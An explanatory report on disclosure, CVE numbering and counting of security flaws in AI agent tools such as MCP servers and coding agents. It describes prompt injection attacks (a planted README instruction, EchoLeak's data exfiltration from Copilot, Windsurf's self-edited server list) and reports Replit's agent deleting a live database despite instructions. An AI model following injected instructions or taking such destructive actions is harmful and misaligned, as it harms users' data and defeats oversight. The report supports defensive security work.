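# How security flaws in AI agent tools are disclosed, numbered and counted

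## Agent tools, their flaws, and the databases that record them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. A language model by itself only produces text, so every action depends on ordinary software around the model. This software, called AI agent tooling, includes coding assistants, agent frameworks, workflow builders, gateways, and the servers and plug-ins that connect a model to files, databases and web services.

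Vulnerabilities, or flaws, in agent tooling are weaknesses that let someone break a security boundary the product should maintain. People who find them usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means reporting the flaw privately to whoever can fix it, then publishing the details in a public notice, called an advisory, after a fix or a deadline. Many flaws also get an identifier in a worldwide list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which security teams use to work out what to patch. The number of published flaws in agent tooling has climbed steeply since late 2024. How well that rise reflects the software's safety depends on which flaws people find, report and number, and on which kinds of failure the lists cover.

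### How an agent calls a tool

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes an agent's work as a loop. The model plans, selects a tool, gets a result and plans again until it reaches the goal, uses up its budget or refuses to continue. A tool is a function the model can request, such as a web search, a file read or a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).

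Developers used to write a separate connector for each data source they wanted a model to reach. On 25 November 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released an open standard to replace these connectors and announced it in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*.

The documentation for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines three participants (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The host is the AI application that a person uses, such as Claude Code or Visual Studio Code. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. The client is a component inside the host that maintains the connection to one server, so a host connected to five servers runs five clients. A local server runs on the user's own machine and usually serves one client, while a remote server runs on a company's systems and serves many.

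To learn what a server offers, the client sends it a `tools/list` request. The server answers with each tool's name, a description in plain language, and a schema, which sets out the inputs that the tool accepts and their types. The host merges the lists from all its servers and gives the result to the model. Dehghantanha uses the example of a user who asks a coding assistant to find trending Python projects and set up a local copy. One of the calls that follow might go like this:

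1. The user types the request, and the host passes it to the model along with the list of tools.
2. The model produces a short piece of structured text that names a tool, say `clone_repository`, and fills in its arguments, in this case the web address of a project. Nothing has happened outside the model yet.
3. The host picks this text out of the model's output and finds the server that offers the tool. The client for that server sends it a `tools/call` request with the name and the arguments.
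4. The server's own code takes the arguments and does the work. For a local tool that often means getting the operating system to run a program or open a file. For a remote one it often means calling a web service with the user's credentials.
5. The server returns the result, the host adds it to the text that the model works from, and the loop starts again. The model may next read the project's README file and then request a shell command to install the project.

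The host can ask a person to approve a call between steps 2 and 3. The first edition of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), states that "there SHOULD always be a human in the loop" with the ability to refuse a call, and the July 2026 edition, Model Context Protocol (2026), keeps that sentence. In technical standards, a capitalised SHOULD marks a recommendation, not a requirement, so a host that runs every call without asking can still conform to the protocol. Several popular coding agents let users turn off these approval requests.

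### Where the flaws sit

Step 4 is the obvious place to look for flaws because it turns a model's text into an action on a real machine. Dehghantanha recommends treating the model as an "untrusted code generator" and validating its output before anything executes. Developers do not always manage this. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 flaws across 11 frameworks that allow remote code execution, which means an outsider can run programs on the machine.

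The cloning tool might build its command by appending the address to `git clone` and passing the whole line to the shell. A semicolon separates shell commands, so if the address contains a semicolon followed by a second command, the machine runs both. This flaw is called command injection, and clients can have it too. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* includes an attack in which a malicious server sends the client a sign-in address with commands hidden in it, which run when the client opens the address through a shell.

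A file-reading tool that should stay inside one project folder can have a path traversal flaw. Two dots in a file path mean the folder above, so `../../.ssh/id_rsa` points outside the project. If the server does not check where the path leads, it may return the user's private login key.

A server with missing authentication carries out requests without checking who sent them. Developers can easily overlook this flaw if they assume the requests will come from an AI assistant. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a tutorial from a maker of security-testing software, describes an MCP server as a web API, a program that takes requests from any client able to send them. An attacker can therefore bypass the model and send requests directly to the server. The tutorial also describes a related permissions mistake, in which a server hides a tool from some users but still runs it if they call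 it.

The damage depends on where the server runs. Local servers have the same privileges as the client, according to the Model Context Protocol guidance, so an attacker who gets a command into one can reach whatever the client can.

None of these mistakes is unique to AI. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) classified the coding errors in 295 advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026 and that mention language-model components. It found no new type of error specific to language models. Code injection appeared 24 times, unsafe deserialisation (loading stored data in a way that lets the data run code) 22 times, and path traversal 18 times. Command injection appeared 22 times under a general label and 19 times under a narrower one for operating-system commands.

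That result needs some care because a keyword search picked the advisories, and 35 of the 295 concerned packages whose function is unrelated to language models. A bigger problem is that an advisory's label describes the error in the code but not how an attacker reaches it, so it could hardly show a model's part in an attack even where the model had one. Shifat and colleagues make this point themselves, using a flaw in the package spacy-llm. The flaw is correctly labelled code injection, but the label does not show that an attacker would reach the faulty code through prompt templates and model-generated content.

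Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in material a model reads, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. It enters at step 5, in the material that tools return. In Dehghantanha's example, the attacker adds a line to the project's README telling the AI to download and run a program from the attacker's site. The host adds the README to the model's working text, the model requests the shell command, and the shell tool runs it. All the conventional code in that chain works as its developers intended. The attack succeeds because the model cannot reliably separate the user's instructions from text that arrived with the data, and because it is allowed to run shell commands unchecked. People disagree about whether the CVE rules should count such a case as a vulnerability.

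The two kinds of weakness often work together. A line planted in the README might get the model to call the cloning tool with an address that contains an attacker's command, which the tool then runs because of the command injection flaw. Shifat and colleagues closely read a random sample of 100 advisories and sorted them by a list of risks specific to language-model applications. Prompt injection figured in 18, and 37 fitted more than one category.

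### The databases

The CVE list gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability one identifier, made up of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number, so that vendors, researchers and customers can refer to the same flaw. The MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit, started the list in 1999 and runs it with funding from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A CVE record can consist of only a description, the affected product and versions, and a link to a public source. Several hundred other organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), assign most of the identifiers, each within a stated scope.

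GitHub, where many open-source developers keep their code, runs its own advisory database. Each GitHub Security Advisory (GHSA) has its own identifier and lists the affected packages, the version ranges, a severity rating and the type of weakness. Only some advisories also have a CVE identifier, because a maintainer can publish an advisory without requesting one. GitHub staff review advisories for the main package collections, and GitHub also imports other CVE records without review. Organising the data by package suits agent tooling. Of the 295 advisories that Shifat and colleagues gathered, 162 concerned packages on PyPI, the main Python collection, and 96 concerned packages on npm, the main JavaScript one.

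The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which is built from the CVE list. NIST adds details to some of the CVE records, a process called enrichment. The two most important details are a flaw's severity score and its weakness type. The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a formula that rates severity from 0 to 10. The type comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of programming and design error. Shifat and colleagues took their categories of coding error from the CWE. NIST cut back enrichment in 2026, so an NVD entry may now hold little beyond the original CVE record.

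Security teams look for evidence of real attacks in catalogues of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV). CISA has kept one since November 2021. It adds a flaw only if the flaw has a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear remedy, such as a patch. The company VulnCheck keeps a separate, longer catalogue. Attackers seldom disclose their attacks, so a flaw's absence from both catalogues is weak evidence that nobody has exploited it.

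The command injection flaw in the cloning tool may appear in all of these databases or in none. If the maintainer publishes an advisory on GitHub and gets a CVE identifier for it, the flaw appears in GitHub's database, on the CVE list and in the NVD, and it could be added to a KEV catalogue if an attack is confirmed. If the maintainer publishes the advisory but never requests an identifier, only GitHub's database will list it. The NVD and CISA both work from CVE identifiers, so neither would list the flaw even if attackers were exploiting it. A flaw in a closed-source desktop assistant may have a CVE record and an NVD entry but appear in GitHub's database only as an unreviewed import. If a maintainer fixes the bug in a routine release without mentioning it, no database will record it. Anyone who counts flaws from one source will therefore miss some, and combining sources requires matching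 identifiers to avoid counting the same flaw twice.

### The growth of MCP

The amount of software that could contain these mistakes has grown very fast. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) track downloads of the MCP software development kits, the libraries programmers use to build clients and servers, in *Two Years of MCP Builders*. Monthly downloads rose from near zero in November 2024 to more than 90 million in November 2025, and to more than 700 million in the 30 days up to 23 November 2026. In *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), Anthropic reported more than 10,000 active public MCP servers in December 2025. By then ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the code editor Cursor had all adopted the protocol.

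Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated build systems fetch the same library repeatedly. Tool calls are a closer measure. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' MCP tool calls in August 2026 were 98 times their January level, but it gives no starting figure, so the growth could be from a very small base. All these numbers come from organisations that promote the protocol. Still, they all show growth, and the increase would be very large even if the figures were heavily exaggerated.

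### Five things that people confuse

Claims about the security of agent tools often fail to distinguish between an existing flaw, a discovered flaw, a reported flaw, a numbered flaw and an attack. Suppose the developer of the cloning tool wrote the unsafe line in January. The flaw exists from that day, but no database can count it because nobody knows about it yet. In April a researcher reads the code and spots the problem, which makes it a discovered flaw, though an attacker could have found it in February and kept quiet.

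A flaw is reported when a researcher tells the maintainer about it. Under coordinated disclosure, the details then stay private for an agreed period, called the embargo. The flaw is numbered when a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) assigns it a CVE identifier. This can happen during the embargo or months after publication, or it may never happen. CVE counts include only numbered flaws. They can double in a year because more people looked for flaws or more maintainers requested identifiers, even if developers made no more mistakes than before.

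An attack occurs when somebody uses a weakness against a real target. It can come before anyone reports the weakness, or long after the fix, on machines whose owners have not updated. Nobody has confirmed an attack for most numbered flaws. An attack also does not need a flaw in the conventional code. In the README example, the shell tool has no bug to fix, but the attacker's program still runs.

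## How a reported flaw becomes a CVE record

After a researcher finds the unsafe line in the cloning tool, somebody has to report the flaw, reproduce it, fix it, and find a CNA that will assign it an identifier and publish the CVE record. Somebody may also have to correct the record later. The order of these steps varies, since the CVE Program does not require any particular disclosure policy and a maintainer can release a fix before or after requesting an identifier.

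### The private report

The researcher first needs a private way to reach people who can change the code. Open-source projects usually give instructions in a file called SECURITY.md or accept private reports through GitHub, but young projects sometimes do neither. In January 2026 a maintainer of the open-source coding agent OpenCode, who posts as thdxr, said that a researcher's report had gone to an unmonitored address from a different project. The maintainer blamed the lack of a proper SECURITY.md and their own inexperience. The team was receiving hundreds of issues a day and was only then learning how the CVE process works.

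Established projects can be slow to respond to reports too. The security company Wiz reported serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used across much of the web, on 24 August 2026. PHP's security team acknowledged the reports four weeks later, on 21 September, according to a timeline quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

A good report saves the maintainers work. In *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, Daniel Stenberg (2026), the lead developer of curl, says a report should open with a few sentences, written by a person, that explain the problem and the harm it could do. It should also include a reproducer (a script that triggers the flaw), the affected versions and, if possible, a patch. curl is a program and code library for transferring data over networks. It is not agent tooling, but its maintainers describe in unusual detail how they handle flaws.

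They also have a lot of reports to handle. Stenberg (2026, posts including *curl on OSS-Scanner*) says that every one of the hundreds curl received in the last few months involved AI. Invented flaws, once the main complaint about AI-written reports, have practically disappeared since spring 2026. The reports are now mostly accurate, but there are too many of them.

### Reproduction and the fix

The maintainers next have to reproduce the problem and decide whether it breaks a security boundary. On 5 November 2026 Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for flaws, sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and all 41 needed fixing. Three others were not bugs, and the patch suggested in the last report would have created the weakness it warned about. The confirmation rate was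 11%, partly because Stenberg and the other maintainers had decided to raise the threshold for the lowest severity level.

Other projects have seen a similar surge. rclone, a tool for copying files to and from cloud storage, received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month in 2026. Its maintainer, Nick Craig-Wood, found something worth attention in about 75% of them (quoted in Willison, 2026).

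For a serious flaw, the maintainers write the fix in a private copy of the code. Under curl's disclosure policy, only the reporter and the security team have access, and the team must release the fix within 48 hours of making it public. The release schedule can delay a finished fix. When an Anthropic researcher reported a high-severity curl flaw on 15 September 2026, the team confirmed it within hours but shortened the release cycle only from eight weeks to six. Stenberg and the other maintainers feared that rushing further would cause new mistakes.

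### Finding a CNA

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, give first refusal to the CNA with the most appropriate scope. A reporter therefore looks for one in this order:

1. The product's maker, if it is a CNA. The CVE Program publishes a list of CNAs with their scopes and contacts. Microsoft, Google and GitHub all make coding agents, and all three are CNAs.
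2. Another CNA whose scope covers the flaw. For open-source projects on GitHub this is often GitHub itself. The maintainer drafts an advisory in the project's repository and requests an identifier from there, so the route depends on the maintainer's cooperation. Some security companies can also number flaws that their own researchers find, and the rules advise them to leave out products that another CNA covers.
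3. A CNA of last resort, such as MITRE.

Reports of flaws in most agent tools have to start at the second step, because public MCP servers far outnumber CNAs and most CNAs have nothing to do with MCP.

The rules set deadlines for flaws that are already public. If the first CNA declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a Root (an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs) must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If one does, the Root must have another CNA assign an identifier within another 72 hours. A CNA also loses its right of first refusal if it accepts requests only under terms that restrict assignment or publication.

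When a flaw is still private, the CVE Program requires CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to answer requests "in a timely manner" but sets no specific deadline. If the CNA decides that there is no vulnerability, the requester must use the dispute process. If the CNA accepts the flaw but chooses not to number it, the requester can turn to a CNA of last resort.

GitHub is one of the places where requests for identifiers are now delayed. According to Willison, Craig-Wood wrote on the forum Hacker News that GitHub used to assign an identifier in two or three days and now takes three or four weeks. rclone therefore releases fixed versions with "CVE-PENDING" in the release notes. Its users can install the fix, but they have no identifier to search for until one is assigned.

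A project that becomes a CNA avoids that wait. Stenberg's *a CVE dispute* (2026) explains that curl took on the role and no longer needs an outsider to assign its CVE numbers. A CNA still can't ignore flaws it finds tiresome. curl's maintainers considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but Stenberg concluded that the appeals process would then let someone else assign CVE numbers to the real flaws among them.

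### Reservation, publication and correction

A CNA can reserve an identifier while the details are still private, so the advisory, release notes and CVE record can all carry the same number on the day of publication. If nobody ever discloses the flaw, the CNA must reject the identifier.

CVE identifiers are not a running count, partly because CNAs can reserve numbers in batches before they need them, and some of those numbers are never used for a flaw. The number in CVE-2026-92392, the high-severity curl flaw, therefore doesn't show how many flaws had been published in 2026. The year in an identifier is also an unreliable date, because the CVE Program's rules allow it to be the year of first disclosure, of the record's publication or of the reservation. A record with a 2026 number may first appear in 2027. A meaningful count has to use published records and leave out rejected ones.

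To publish a record, the CNA needs a description, at least one product that is or may be affected, the type or cause of the flaw, and a public reference. Once the CNA has made an identifier public, it should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. If it misses the deadline, its Root can tell a CNA of last resort to publish instead.

curl's current practice fits awkwardly with that deadline. The project works on minor flaws in public, so anyone can see an identifier as soon as the maintainers assign it. They send the record to the CVE list only when the fixed version comes out, which Stenberg says may be several weeks later. Whether this breaks the rule depends on whether an open draft in a project's repository counts as public disclosure.

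Published records can change. CNAs should correct errors that matter and add information such as a newly available fix. They can merge two records that describe one flaw, split one record into several, or reject a record because the flaw turned out not to exist. If people disagree about a record, it can stay on the list with a "disputed" tag and an explanation. Under the rules, CNAs should also weigh the effort of an update against the record's age and the value of the new information, so minor mistakes in an old record may go uncorrected.

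### How the rules count flaws

The basic unit is a flaw that developers can fix independently of any other. The CVE Program's rules lead to these results:

| Situation | Identifiers |
|---|---|
| Two bugs that developers can fix separately | Two |
| Two bugs, where the CNA is unsure whether developers can fix them separately | One |
| A bug that occurs only when another bug occurs | One for the pair |
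| Several products containing the same faulty code | One for all |
| Several products making the same mistake in separate code | One each |
| Several products, where the CNA is unsure whether they share the code | One each |
| Several products using a specification insecurely, where a secure way exists | One for each vulnerable implementation |
| Several products using a specification that has no secure option | One for all |

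Some of these rules are mandatory and others are recommendations. The count is lower when it is unclear whether flaws need separate fixes, and higher when it is unclear whether code is shared.

Suppose the server with the cloning tool also has a tool for updating projects, and both pass an unchecked address to the shell. If both tools call one shared function, a single repair fixes them and the CNA assigns one identifier. If the developer wrote the unsafe line twice, each tool needs its own repair and there will probably be two identifiers. The same rule applies if 50 other servers have the weakness. One identifier covers them all if their developers copied the shared function. If each developer made the mistake separately, there are 50 more identifiers, although the danger to users is the same.

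The rules on specifications matter a great deal for MCP because thousands of programs implement the same protocol. If 100 servers have a flaw that the protocol allowed them to avoid, each known case gets its own CVE number, but if the protocol left no secure option, all 100 share one. A disagreement about whether the fault lies in the protocol or the servers can therefore change the count a hundredfold.

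When a product updates a faulty library, the update does not get a new identifier, and the product's advisory should cite the library's existing one. If a fix is incomplete, the CNA can either keep the old identifier or assign a new one for the remaining flaw.

### The case of mcp-remote

CVE-2025-6514 shows the process working quickly. The flaw affected mcp-remote, a small program that connects AI applications that support only local MCP servers to remote ones. A malicious server could use the sign-in step to run commands on the user's machine. JFrog's Or Peles found the flaw, according to the company's advisory, *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025). JFrog sells tools for managing and securing software.

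mcp-remote's main maintainer, Glen Maddern, was an individual developer, so there was no vendor CNA to ask. JFrog is a CNA, and it numbered the flaw itself. The dates come mainly from the CVE Program's record (2025), which has the same title as the advisory, and from the entry in GitHub's database. All times are in UTC.

- 23 June 2025, 09:47: JFrog reserved the identifier.
- 9 July, 12:41: JFrog published the CVE record, with a severity score of 9.6 out of 10.
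- 9 July, 13:05: CISA added an assessment that recorded no known exploitation.
- 9 July, 13:15: the flaw appeared in the NVD.
- 9 July, 15:30: GitHub (2025) listed it in its advisory database.
- 9 July, 18:08: GitHub finished its review.

The identifier was reserved 16 days before the record was published, and GitHub completed its review less than five and a half hours after publication. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) appeared the same day. It told users of versions 0.0.5 through 0.1.15 to upgrade to 0.1.16 and thanked Maddern for a prompt fix.

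None of these sources gives the date JFrog first contacted Maddern, so the length of the embargo is unknown. *PT-2025-28894* (2025), from the database of another security company, Positive Technologies, dates the flaw to 17 June without explanation. The fixed version may have come out that day, in which case users could install it six days before JFrog reserved a CVE number and about three weeks before the public learned why it mattered.

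JFrog was the finder, the CNA and the publisher here, which removed most of the waiting between organisations. An independent researcher would have had to get Maddern to request a number through GitHub or persuade another CNA to take the case.

### How long GitHub's review takes

Developers who rely on GitHub's warnings must still wait after publication. GitHub's staff have to review an advisory before it can trigger Dependabot alerts, which automatically tell developers when their project uses a vulnerable package.

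The largest recent measurement of this delay comes from *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI's part in security fixes. It collected all 35,774 reviewed advisories in GitHub's database on 23 September 2026. These cover open-source software in general, of which agent tools are only a part. An advisory reaches the database by one of two main routes. On the direct route, a maintainer publishes an advisory in the project's own GitHub repository. On the NVD route, the information appears first in the NVD, and GitHub picks it up from there. The mcp-remote entry probably took the NVD route, since it repeats the wording of JFrog's record and appeared about two hours after the NVD's entry.

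The researchers then searched the projects' histories for signs of coding agents, such as an agent's account name or a credit in the message attached to a code change, and linked these signs to the fixes cited in advisories. They removed 29 advisories that had been falsely matched because of a person's name, which left 469. In 448 of these, an agent was credited in the change itself. The other 21 had weaker evidence, such as a file of instructions for an agent somewhere in the project. Claude was the most common tool, followed by Copilot and Cursor.

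The researchers could identify one of the two routes for 468 of the advisories and compare the review delay for these with that of two other groups. They measured the delay from first publication at the source to GitHub's review.

| Group | Advisories | Share on the direct route | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of a coding agent | 468 | 82.5% | 21.95 days |
| Others published in the same months | 12,951 | 80.1% | 19.45 days |
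| Published July 2022 to August 2025 | 10,403 | 44.3% | 35.23 days |

A group's mean delay depends on how many advisories take each route and on how long each route takes:

mean delay = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *n*

Here *p* is the share on the direct route, *d* is the mean delay on that route and *n* is the mean delay on the NVD route. Segal and colleagues split each difference between two groups into a part due to *p* and a part due to *d* and *n*.

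The mean delay for agent-linked advisories was 13.28 days shorter than for the older group. Of that difference, 7.84 days came from the larger share on the direct route and 5.44 from shorter waits within the routes. Compared with advisories from the same months, the agent-linked ones took 2.50 days longer on average. Almost all of that difference came from waits within the routes, and the uncertainty range for that part included zero. The study is therefore not good evidence that an agent's involvement in a fix speeds up or slows down GitHub's review.

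The improvement is less certain than the table suggests. The collection holds only advisories that GitHub had reviewed by 23 September, so the slowest cases from recent months are missing and the recent means are probably too low. A few very long waits can also raise a mean far above the usual delay. Even so, a mean of about three weeks is long for anyone who depends on automatic alerts, because the details of the flaw are already public by then.

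### Embargoes under strain

An embargo helps users if outsiders don't find the flaw on their own while it is private, and if users have some time to install the public fix before attackers work out what it repairs. AI makes both conditions less likely to hold.

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, saw the second problem in August 2026. The flaw was a path traversal in cohttp, an OCaml library for web servers. According to OCaml's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026), the language's security team received a report on 11 August, a proposed fix became public on 14 August, and the fixed version came out on 20 August. Madhavapeddy's *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026) describes requests that matched the bug arriving at a live web server within minutes of the proposal, when users still had six days to wait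 for the release.

The server log is suggestive, but it is a single case, and automated scanners constantly try path traversal on public websites. Madhavapeddy's more worrying observation is that coding agents could find the flaw from only a rough idea of it. An attacker might therefore not have needed to see the patch. The model Claude Fable refused the task, but Willison reports that Madhavapeddy completed it with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

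Some embargoes have already become shorter. Linux distributors get advance warning of flaws through a private mailing list called distros. In April 2025, curl's policy listed the maximum embargo on that list as 14 days, and the current version lists it as seven.

curl went further on 26 October 2026. It now asks people to report flaws of low or medium severity as public issues on GitHub, and keeps only high and critical ones private. The main reason was exhaustion. Stenberg describes maintainers who were "brought to the brink", and says that the team could quickly place over 90% of recent submissions below high severity. In public, outsiders can help to judge a report, improve the fix and look for related mistakes before the release. Researchers with AI tools were already doing that kind of checking, but only after curl had announced its fixes.

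The change gives attackers more time to exploit a minor flaw before users can install a release that fixes it, which Stenberg admits and calls unfortunate. However, the earlier secrecy was fairly weak. The old curl policy already let developers merge minor fixes in public as long as they did not mention security, and an AI model that reads every code change may recognize those fixes anyway. OCaml's security team similarly lets anyone report low-impact issues in public but says high-impact ones should go to the team privately.

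In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, Emily Fox (2026) defends coordinated disclosure on behalf of the software company Red Hat, arguing that the speed of AI cannot override the need for a process that people run and that depends on trust. Another, more practical argument for coordinated disclosure is that most users cannot repair the code themselves and have to wait for a release. If attackers can act within minutes of seeing a fix, maintainers have more reason to keep it private until that release is ready. On this view, the mistake in the cohttp case was to propose the fix in public six days early.

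A private fix protects users less if somebody else finds the same flaw in the meantime. Stenberg thought other people would probably have found the 45 problems in the Anthropic email if the scanner had not. If that is generally true, a long embargo mostly keeps defenders uninformed, while a short one can still give them a release to install before the details spread. The four weeks PHP took to acknowledge a serious report are therefore much harder to justify than the 48 hours curl allows itself between publishing a fix for a serious flaw and releasing it.

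## Agent failures that the CVE rules leave out

The flaws in mcp-remote and cohttp were both in code that the maintainers could fix and agreed to fix. In many agent failures, the fault may instead lie in a company's own servers, in a model that follows the wrong instructions, or in a design that its maker defends. Whether these failures get a CVE number depends on how CNAs interpret the definition of a vulnerability.

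### What counts, and who decides

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality (by reading data), integrity (by changing data) or availability (by stopping a system from working). The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an "explicit or implicit security policy", meaning the limits a product should enforce, whether or not anyone wrote them down.

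The CNA that handles a request decides whether the case qualifies. If a product's maker says that a vulnerability exists, CNAs should agree, but there is no equivalent rule for a maker's denial. The CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024) include a comment that the programme has no way to block an assignment, so a maker who objects can only dispute the record afterwards. CNAs that can't decide after an honest effort should assign a number.

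A maker's refusal still matters a lot in practice. The maker is often the CNA that gets to decide first, it usually knows the product best, and its documentation is the obvious evidence of what the product should allow. Documentation matters especially for default settings. CNAs should treat a default as a vulnerability if it has surprising effects on security or gives an attacker immediate access, but they may make an exception for one that is well documented and widely known. They should not treat a well-documented risky option as a vulnerability if an authorised user has turned it on.

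The README attack, in which a planted line gets a coding agent to download and run an attacker's program, could therefore receive a CVE number or be refused one. A CNA has good grounds for assigning a number if the agent runs shell commands without asking by default. The grounds are much weaker if the user switched off the approval requests, although the damage is the same.

The table applies the current rules to five kinds of case. These rules took effect in August 2026 and are not retroactive, so earlier versions governed the examples, which date from 2025 and early 2026.

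| Kind of case | Example | Position under the current rules |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in a hosted service | Asana's MCP server | Eligible, and the rules recommend a number if the harm could be significant |
| Prompt injection | Windsurf | Eligible if it breaks a security boundary, but slipping past an imperfect filter is not enough |
| Malicious package | postmark-mcp | Barred if it is simply malware, optional if someone turned a real product malicious |
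| Harm from an agent's own conduct | Replit's coding agent | Ineligible unless someone can identify a weakness in the product |
| Behaviour that the maker intends | MCP's way of starting local servers | Depends heavily on the maker's view, though another CNA can disagree |

### Flaws in hosted services

In June 2025 Asana, which makes project-management software, found a bug in the MCP server it had launched the month before. The bug could expose one organisation's data to MCP users in other organisations. Asana took the server offline, fixed the bug and contacted the roughly 1,000 customers affected.

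Customers had nothing to patch, because the faulty code ran only on Asana's servers. The CVE Program's older *CVE Counting Rules* had CNAs check whether a flaw was only in an online service, which counted against assigning a CVE number. The 2024 rules made assignment neutral between technologies, according to *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, an episode of the We Speak CVE podcast with three CVE Board members. CNAs now may not base a decision solely on a product being a cloud service or using AI.

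They should also publish and number a flaw if it could cause significant harm or if outsiders need to assess the risk. Asana's bug arguably met both tests, since customers had to work out which of their data strangers might have seen. But Asana seems to have handled it without a CVE number. Someone else could have requested one after the news broke, but would have had to rely on Asana's account for nearly all the technical evidence.

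A flaw in a hosted AI service can get a CVE number, as EchoLeak did. Aim Security researchers found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's email and files. The attacker sends the victim an email with hidden instructions. When the victim later asks Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieves the email, follows the instructions and puts private data into the web address of an image. The victim's browser then requests the image, which sends the data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and published it as CVE-2025-32711 in June 2025, although customers had nothing to install.

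EchoLeak is weak evidence that hosted AI flaws usually get CVE numbers. Microsoft was both the product's maker and the CNA, and in 2024 it had promised to number critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers didn't need to act. A provider without such a policy can fix the same kind of flaw without publishing a CVE record. Records that cover only hosted services must carry an identifying tag, so anyone can count them, but the number of flaws fixed without a record is unknown.

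### Prompt injection

A prompt injection weakness may have no specific faulty line of code and no version that fixes it, but neither rules out a CVE number. A record has to name a product but doesn't have to identify a line of code. CNAs should assign numbers whether or not a fix exists, and listing fixed versions is recommended but not required.

Some cases have ordinary-looking records. One CWE type, CWE-1427, covers software that fails to make input safe before using it to prompt a language model. CIRCL, a computer security centre in Luxembourg, displays a record of this type for GitLab, a platform for hosting code. The record has the usual version ranges, which end at releases 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2.

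The rule on imperfect defences is a bigger obstacle. Under it, getting past a detection technique that is bound to miss some attacks should not count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or the maker implemented it badly. Many products use a classifier to screen incoming text for injected instructions, and a new phrasing that gets past the classifier would normally not count. EchoLeak had a stronger claim because, besides getting past Microsoft's classifier, it exploited specific gaps that engineers can close, in the code that removed outside links and in the browser restrictions on where images could come from.

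A flaw in Windsurf, an AI code editor, is a harder case. OX Security, which sells software for securing code, describes the attack in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*. A developer visits the attacker's website and copies a harmless-looking prompt, but the site sends Windsurf a different version containing hidden instructions. Windsurf then edits its own list of MCP servers, and the new entry immediately runs the attacker's command. The flaw received the number CVE-2026-30615. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists all versions as affected and no fixed version.

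OX reports the same weakness in Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, but its attacks on them got no CVE numbers. Each tool asks the user to approve at least one step, and the tools' makers consider an approved edit authorised. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* objects that clicking "approve" is not informed consent if the screen doesn't show that the edit will run a command. That seems right as a criticism of the products, but the approval step is at least something a CNA can check when deciding whether to assign a number.

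An earlier Cursor flaw, CVE-2025-54136, shows how small the difference can be between a flaw that gets a CVE and a failure that doesn't. After a user approved a harmless MCP entry, an attacker who could edit the file containing it could swap in a different command, and Cursor would run the new command without asking for approval again.

As with a shared protocol, the number of records depends on where CNAs locate the weakness. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* report that the programme's AI working group places most issues in the applications rather than the models, which favours a separate CVE number for each product.

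### Malicious packages

In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that an npm package called postmark-mcp was stealing email. The package let agents send messages through Postmark, an email delivery service, but Postmark had not made it. Earlier versions worked as advertised, but version 1.0.16 added a line that sent a hidden copy of every message to an address the attacker controlled.

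That line did exactly what its author wanted, so it was not a mistake. CNAs must never treat general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, but they may assign a CVE ID to a product that someone has modified to become malicious. The best-known example is CVE-2024-3094, the backdoor that an attacker hid in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, in 2024.

postmark-mcp falls somewhere between the two. A CNA could see a useful product that turned malicious, or it could see a trap whose early versions were bait. A CVE number would help companies whose scanners look only for CVE identifiers. It would not offer them a fix in the usual sense, because they need to delete the package and replace any passwords or keys that passed through it. Separate malware lists suit that job better. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, keeps one with identifiers that begin with MAL, and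 GitHub publishes malware advisories apart from its ordinary ones. A tally of CVE records will miss most attacks of this type, however common they become.

### Harm from an agent's own conduct

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Replit is a company that hosts software projects. The agent deleted the application's live database, although Lemkin had told it to make no further changes. No outsider had planted instructions, and the database correctly carried out the commands it received.

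The CVE definition fits this case poorly because it starts from a weakness that someone can exploit, but it does not exclude the case completely. The programme lists loss of availability as an example of a security impact, and a CNA might argue that the agent broke an implicit policy against destroying live data. Replit's response partly supports that argument, since the company said it would automatically separate development databases from live ones. A CNA could describe the missing separation as a weakness in a named product and record the change as the fix.

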